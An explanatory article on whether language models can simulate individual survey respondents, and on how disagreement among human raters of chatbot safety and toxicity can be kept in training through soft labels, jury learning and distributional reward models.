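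A score can also exceed 1.00. Suppose every question had two possible answers and people gave their usual answer 90% of the time. They would match their own earlier answer 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82 = 1.10. "85% as accurate as the participants" therefore doesn't mean 85% of the way to a perfect prediction. Consistent answers can also be dishonest, since someone who exaggerates their church attendance equally in both surveys will look perfectly reliable.

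### What changed when the researchers tried again

In late 2026, Park and colleagues revised the study, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and removing 27 survey questions that were too similar to questions in the interview. Survey accuracy hardly changed, at 69.4%. The transcript contained the answer outright in about one case in ten, and in another four in ten it contained something the model could infer the answer from. For instance, the model could infer that a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work.

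The revision did not support the team's 2024 conclusion that simulations based on interviews were more effective than those based on the person's answers to other survey questions and games. The interview-based simulations had clearly done better in 2024 (0.85 against 0.76), but in the revision the two did equally well on the survey, and combining them added about three percentage points. The earlier test had withheld every answer in the same category as the question to be predicted, while the later one withheld only the questions themselves, which probably helped the survey-based simulations catch up.

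Interviews did not help predict what people did with money in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based simulations were off by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act when something is at stake.

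The revised study also tested whether the simulated population resembled the real one.

| Measure | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interviews and surveys | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of effects in five experiments, relative to real participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

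The simulated people were too alike, and their opinions followed party lines more closely than real people's do. More information about each person roughly halved these distortions. A simulation can therefore be fairly accurate about individuals and still give a misleading picture of the public.

Training on people's answers did somewhat better here than putting them in a prompt. When the researchers trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' responses, it closed 69% of the gap between the demographic simulations and real people on a typical measure of distortion. Claude Opus 5.5, with interviews and surveys in its prompt, closed 53.5%. The trained model had faults too, such as giving nearly everyone the same answer in the games.

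*Identity from the Outside* calls the original study the strongest evidence so far that a model can reproduce a particular person's answers, but points out that it covers only questionnaires and set tasks. Nobody tested whether a simulation could hold a conversation that would convince the person's friends. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells this kind of simulation, after the original analysis but before the revision.

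Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Few chatbot users would answer questions for two hours, but a shorter interview may be enough. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. However, a random fifth of a two-hour interview still touches on most of its topics, while a 24-minute interview might never reach some of them.

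## When raters disagree about harm: safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Clicks show which replies users enjoy, but developers also need to know which replies could do harm. Usually three to five raters judge each conversation, and the developer keeps the majority answer. To see what information is lost this way, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had more than 100 Americans rate every one of 350 conversations.

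### Why so many raters?

In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters judged its last reply by answering 16 questions about dangerous content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and endorsements. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, Aroyo and colleagues counted that rater's verdict as "unsafe".

The danger is not always obvious. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces a conversation from a companion set of 990 that people in India and the United States rated. The chatbot asks whether the user is going to be okay, and the user says they are fine. The chatbot's last reply is "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One rater might find this considerate, while another might find it cold towards someone who could be in distress.

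With only a few raters, the majority answer depends heavily on whom the developer happens to ask. If 40% of the population would call a reply unsafe, most of a random panel of three will call it unsafe 35% of the time, and most of a panel of five will do so 32% of the time. With 104 raters, this happens less than 2% of the time. A large panel also lets developers compare groups of raters.

Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people and dropped 19 whose work looked careless, such as those who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were 57 women and 47 men. Of these, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial, and nearly half belonged to Generation Z. Everyone rated every conversation, so groups could not differ because one had seen worse replies.

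### Raters, groups and experts

Just over 60% of the 36,400 ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A majority label would be the same for a vote of 53 to 51 as for a unanimous one. It would also hide any pattern in which raters disagreed with the majority.

Such patterns are hard to pin down. Aroyo and colleagues measured agreement within each racial or ethnic group. Latino raters had the highest agreement on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. Both results can be true if the reliability measure corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does. The groups were also small. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some characteristics influenced ratings more than others.

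The gap between the raters and the company's own specialists was larger. A trust and safety expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. This expert label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30% (about 105 conversations), and the reverse happened on 4% (about 14).

These experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may notice violations that other people miss. They may also be stricter than the public. The labels alone cannot show which explanation is right. In either case, a developer who trained a model on the majority's labels would teach it to accept about 105 replies that the experts considered unsafe.

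### Training on the split

The simplest way to keep the disagreement is to train on soft labels. If s is the share of raters who called a reply unsafe, and q is the probability that the model gives to "unsafe", the error is

error = −[s × ln(q) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − q)]

Suppose 60% of raters called a reply unsafe and 40% called it safe. The soft label sets s to 0.6, while a majority label sets it to 1.

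| Model's probability of "unsafe" | Error with the majority label | Error with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Training on the soft label penalises the confidence that training on the majority label rewards. Treating each rater's answer as a separate training example has the same effect, because the total error on three examples marked "unsafe" and two marked "safe" is exactly five times the error on one example with s = 0.6.

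A soft label does not show which raters made up the 40%. If a comment mocks transgender people, a developer may want to give more weight to transgender raters, and needs to know how those raters would judge it.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) therefore models each rater separately. It uses 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. If scores of 1 or more count as toxic, these raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

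The model works rather like a film recommendation system. It predicts the score a rater would give a comment by combining numerical descriptions of the comment, the individual rater and the rater's groups, such as gender and political affiliation. Most of the 17,280 raters had labelled only about 20 comments, so the model has to use information from people with similar answers.

| What the model uses | Average error on the 0–4 scale |
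|---|---|
| The comment | 0.90 |
| The comment and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the groups and the individual | 0.61 |

Knowing a rater's demographic groups accounted for less than a third of the total improvement. Demographic balance is therefore a poor substitute for modelling individuals, though who is in the data still matters. The model that used only the comment was much less accurate for Black raters (an average error of 1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83). The full model nearly closed this gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62.

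Jury learning uses these predictions to make a decision:

1. The developer decides who should fill the seats of a jury, for example six women and six men.
2. The system randomly picks raters who fit the description and predicts each one's score.
3. It averages the scores to get the jury's verdict.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median verdict.

Suppose the model predicts that women would rate a comment 1.8 on average and men 0.6, and the developer removes any comment that averages above 1. With a jury of six women and six men, the predicted average is 1.2 and the developer removes the comment, but with two women and ten men, the average is 0.8 and the developer keeps it.

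To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators from online communities and analysed 16 of their juries. On average, 74% of the raters behind each label in the dataset were White. The moderators' juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White jurors, and using them changed 14% of the system's decisions. The choice of jury therefore matters, but these results don't show that the new decisions were better. The jurors are also simulations of real people, who never see the comments they supposedly judge.

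### When a small group loses badly

Developers usually train chatbots on comparisons between replies and merge everyone's choices into one reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people want different things, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies.

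Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot how to lose weight quickly. Ninety find a strict calorie limit slightly more useful than general advice. The other ten have a history of eating disorders, and the calorie limit could seriously harm them.

| Reply | Benefit to each of the 90 | Benefit to each of the 10 | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strict calorie limit | 6 | −40 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
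| General advice on food and exercise | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.55 |
| "See a doctor" | 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.05 |

The calorie limit gets the highest reward, although its average benefit is the lowest. Changing −40 to −4,000 would make no difference, because a comparison records only which reply a person prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about advice on paying for college, in which most users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants.

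The Borda count also differs from majority rule. Suppose 60 raters rank three replies A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A 60% majority prefers A to each of the others, so A's count is 0.6. But 40% prefer B to A and everyone prefers B to C, so B's count is (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7, and B wins. If the 60 falsely rank B last, B's count falls to 0.4 and A wins. Raters who understand the system therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

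The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any reply any score, so it describes real training only approximately. The reward does rank replies by average benefit if the differences between people are random variation of equal size for every reply. This condition fails when a reply is harmless to most people and dangerous to a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

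Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each reply, so that the developer can see where people's judgements conflict. They tested it on a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The data given to the reward models did not show which criterion the raters had used. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful reply a higher score for 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. One version of the new model, which used a score near the bottom of each reply's predicted spread, did so for 13%. It was almost as accurate about helpfulness (66%, against 68% for the ordinary model).

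Scoring replies this cautiously gives a few strong objectors something close to a veto. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

### How much of the disagreement is error?

Methods that preserve disagreement will also preserve mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences from careless answers and badly designed questions. Their scoring rule could also magnify slips. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of the questions would call 28% of harmless replies unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶), because one wrong "yes" among the 16 questions is enough.

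One way to estimate error is to give raters the same item twice. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not, and disagreed on 34.1% of them. When 96 comments came up again in later batches, the raters gave the same label as before 93.4% of the time on average.

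The raters were too consistent for inconsistency to be the main cause of the splits. A rater who repeats a label 93.4% of the time departs from their usual answer about 3.4% of the time, so three such raters with identical views would split on only about 10% of comments. This estimate assumes that lapses are equally likely on every comment, and raters may have remembered some of their earlier answers, but inconsistency still leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. The Moroccan raters clearly had different thresholds, since one called 33% of comments sexist and another 55%, although all nine raters in the study did well on clear-cut cases.

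A rater can answer consistently and still be wrong, because they may misread the instructions the same way every time. Chew and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from the items, from raters' stable views and habits, and from temporary conditions such as tiredness.

They applied the approach to the 500 sentence pairs whose four raters had judged the pooled answers and reasons two months later. The raters accepted about 90% of the answers. The table shows, on the model's own scale, how much different sources contributed to the variation in what they accepted.

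| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who was judging the answer | 1.16 |
| The sentence pair | 0.94 |
| The combination of judge and original rater | 0.23 |
| Who had given the answer | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that these raters held stable individual views and were not just making errors about a single truth. The best evidence is that raters tended to stand by their answers to ambiguous items. They had much higher odds of departing from the consensus on these items than on others, but their odds of later rejecting their own answer were about a third lower.

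The variances are less convincing. By Chew and colleagues' criterion, if the disagreement reflected individual views, the original rater and the combination of judge and rater should explain much more of the variance than the sentence pair, but they explained much less. Only the judges' differing strictness suggested individual views, and that estimate is shaky because it comes from only four judges.

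*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same four raters had stable personal habits. A program identified the rater correctly 57% of the time from one answer, made up of a label and its written explanation, compared with 25% for guessing. With the average of 50 answers, it was right 96% of the time. The raters therefore do have stable habits, but these are hard to detect in a single answer. The habits may not reflect differences of opinion, because the program could also have used writing style, such as one rater's tendency to write longer explanations.

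### Which training methods work best?

Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two small Arabic language models on their data in three ways. They compared the models' predictions with the majority label and with the share of raters who called each comment sexist. The table shows results averaged across the two models.

| Training | Macro-F1 against the majority | Average error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|
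| Majority labels | 0.765 | 25 points |
| Soft labels | 0.774 | 23 points |
| A separate output for each rater | 0.774 | 22 points |

Keeping the raters' disagreement did not reduce accuracy, but it had little benefit. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters' judgements on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Neither method that kept the disagreement could reliably predict which comments people would disagree about.

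The models differed much more in the kinds of mistakes they made. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, given instructions and a few examples, scored slightly higher than the trained models. But it tended to flag religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles, while the trained models missed implied sexism. A developer could not tell from the overall scores alone which of these problems a moderation system had.

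Simple methods also did well in a 2025 comparison by Kurniawan and colleagues, cited by Kang and Mussmann (2026) in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*. Soft labels and separate examples for each rater's answer beat more complex approaches.

Kang and Mussmann tried giving more weight to items on which raters agreed, so that a ten-to-nil vote counted about seven times as much as a six-to-four vote. A model that misjudged the toxicity of 5.3% of online comments had a weighted error of only 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on contested comments. Training with these weights did not consistently help. The weighting is also risky when raters are judging harm, because it gives the least weight to mistakes on comments that a large minority objects to, even if those people are the ones the comments hurt.

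Ideally, a developer would pay for extra raters only where people are likely to disagree, but disagreement is hard to predict. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tried to predict from the text alone how widely ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language would vary. Their predictions correlated with the actual variation at about 0.3 to 0.45. These figures may understate how predictable the variation is, because many items had only four or five ratings, too few to measure it well.

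They also measured how far raters formed opposing camps:

opposition = 2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − the middle share)

One comment tells men not to call their girlfriends insulting names, and quotes the names. Three raters called it inoffensive, two called it offensive and nobody chose "maybe", so its score is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. If all five had chosen "maybe", the score would be 0. Comments that split raters into opposing camps were especially hard to predict, and the models often underestimated the conflict.

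### The limit on accuracy

If 60% of people call a reply unsafe and 40% call it safe, no model can match a randomly chosen person more than 60% of the time. The lowest possible error rate on any reply is the share of people who don't give the most common answer. If half of a test consists of replies with this 60/40 split and everyone agrees on the rest, even the best possible model will disagree with a randomly chosen person 20% of the time.

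This limit applies to predictions of individual answers. A model can match the majority of a very large panel every time, even on a reply that splits raters 60–40. But if the test has only three raters per reply, their majority will differ from the large panel's 35% of the time on that reply, and a perfect model will be marked wrong.

Ignoring individual raters' answers can make a task look easier than it is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test accounted for raters who disagreed with the majority.

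The limit is much harder to calculate for real data. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied a model that identifies emotions in online comments and had an error rate of about 39%. At least a third of those errors were unavoidable because people disagree about the emotions. But with only about 3.4 raters per comment, other estimates of the unavoidable share ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. A share above 100% is impossible, so the method that produced it overestimated the unavoidable share.

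Counting careless answers as real disagreement has the same effect. Irony at first seemed more ambiguous than offensiveness, but after Inoshita corrected for estimated random answering, the lowest possible error was about 14% for both. A developer who ignores this noise may therefore give up on improvements that are still possible.

### Should variation be kept for its own sake?

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that preserving disagreement between raters should be an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). On this view, raters' differences reflect different human values, and merging their answers creates an artificial consensus. The paper recommends recruiting raters as carefully as for a survey, publishing each person's answers, and collecting ratings as well as comparisons. When a system has to reach a single decision, it should record the dissent, as courts do when they publish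 minority opinions with a binding ruling.

The small gains in Bazaid and Zubiaga's experiment suggest that accuracy alone is not a strong reason to preserve disagreement. The weight-loss example gives a better reason, because a merged reward can hide serious harm to a few people. This makes disagreement useful for what it reveals, but does not show that it is valuable in itself.

Some disagreements also have a right answer. The DICES questions covered misinformation along with bias and dangerous advice. If 40% of raters believe a false medical claim, a soft label will preserve their mistake. The paper accepts that errors differ from legitimate variation, but also that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

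Chew and colleagues would train on the consensus if difficult items cause most of the disagreement, and keep raters' answers separate if their views differ in stable ways. This seems the better way to choose a training method. The case for storing every answer is strong whatever the cause of the disagreement, because a developer can combine individual labels later but cannot recover them from a majority label.

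### Who decides whose judgement counts?

Developers make many of these choices before any training starts. For instance, developers who drop raters for giving every conversation the same label assume that nobody sincerely found all the replies safe. Outsiders often cannot examine such choices. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites research showing that the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

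Jury learning at least makes the choice explicit. Gordon and colleagues imagine a social network whose members test different juries and agree on one that reserves some seats for the people a discussion concerns. However, the developer still controls the system, which includes a tool that finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. The tool is meant to show how much the outcome depends on who sits on the jury, but a developer could also use it to find a jury that gives the answer they want.

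Even careful recruitment can give one group of raters a built-in majority. Bazaid and Zubiaga required at least one woman among the three raters for each dialect, because a rater's gender can affect judgements of sexism. All three groups ended up with two men and one woman, so the men could outvote the woman on whether a comment was sexist.
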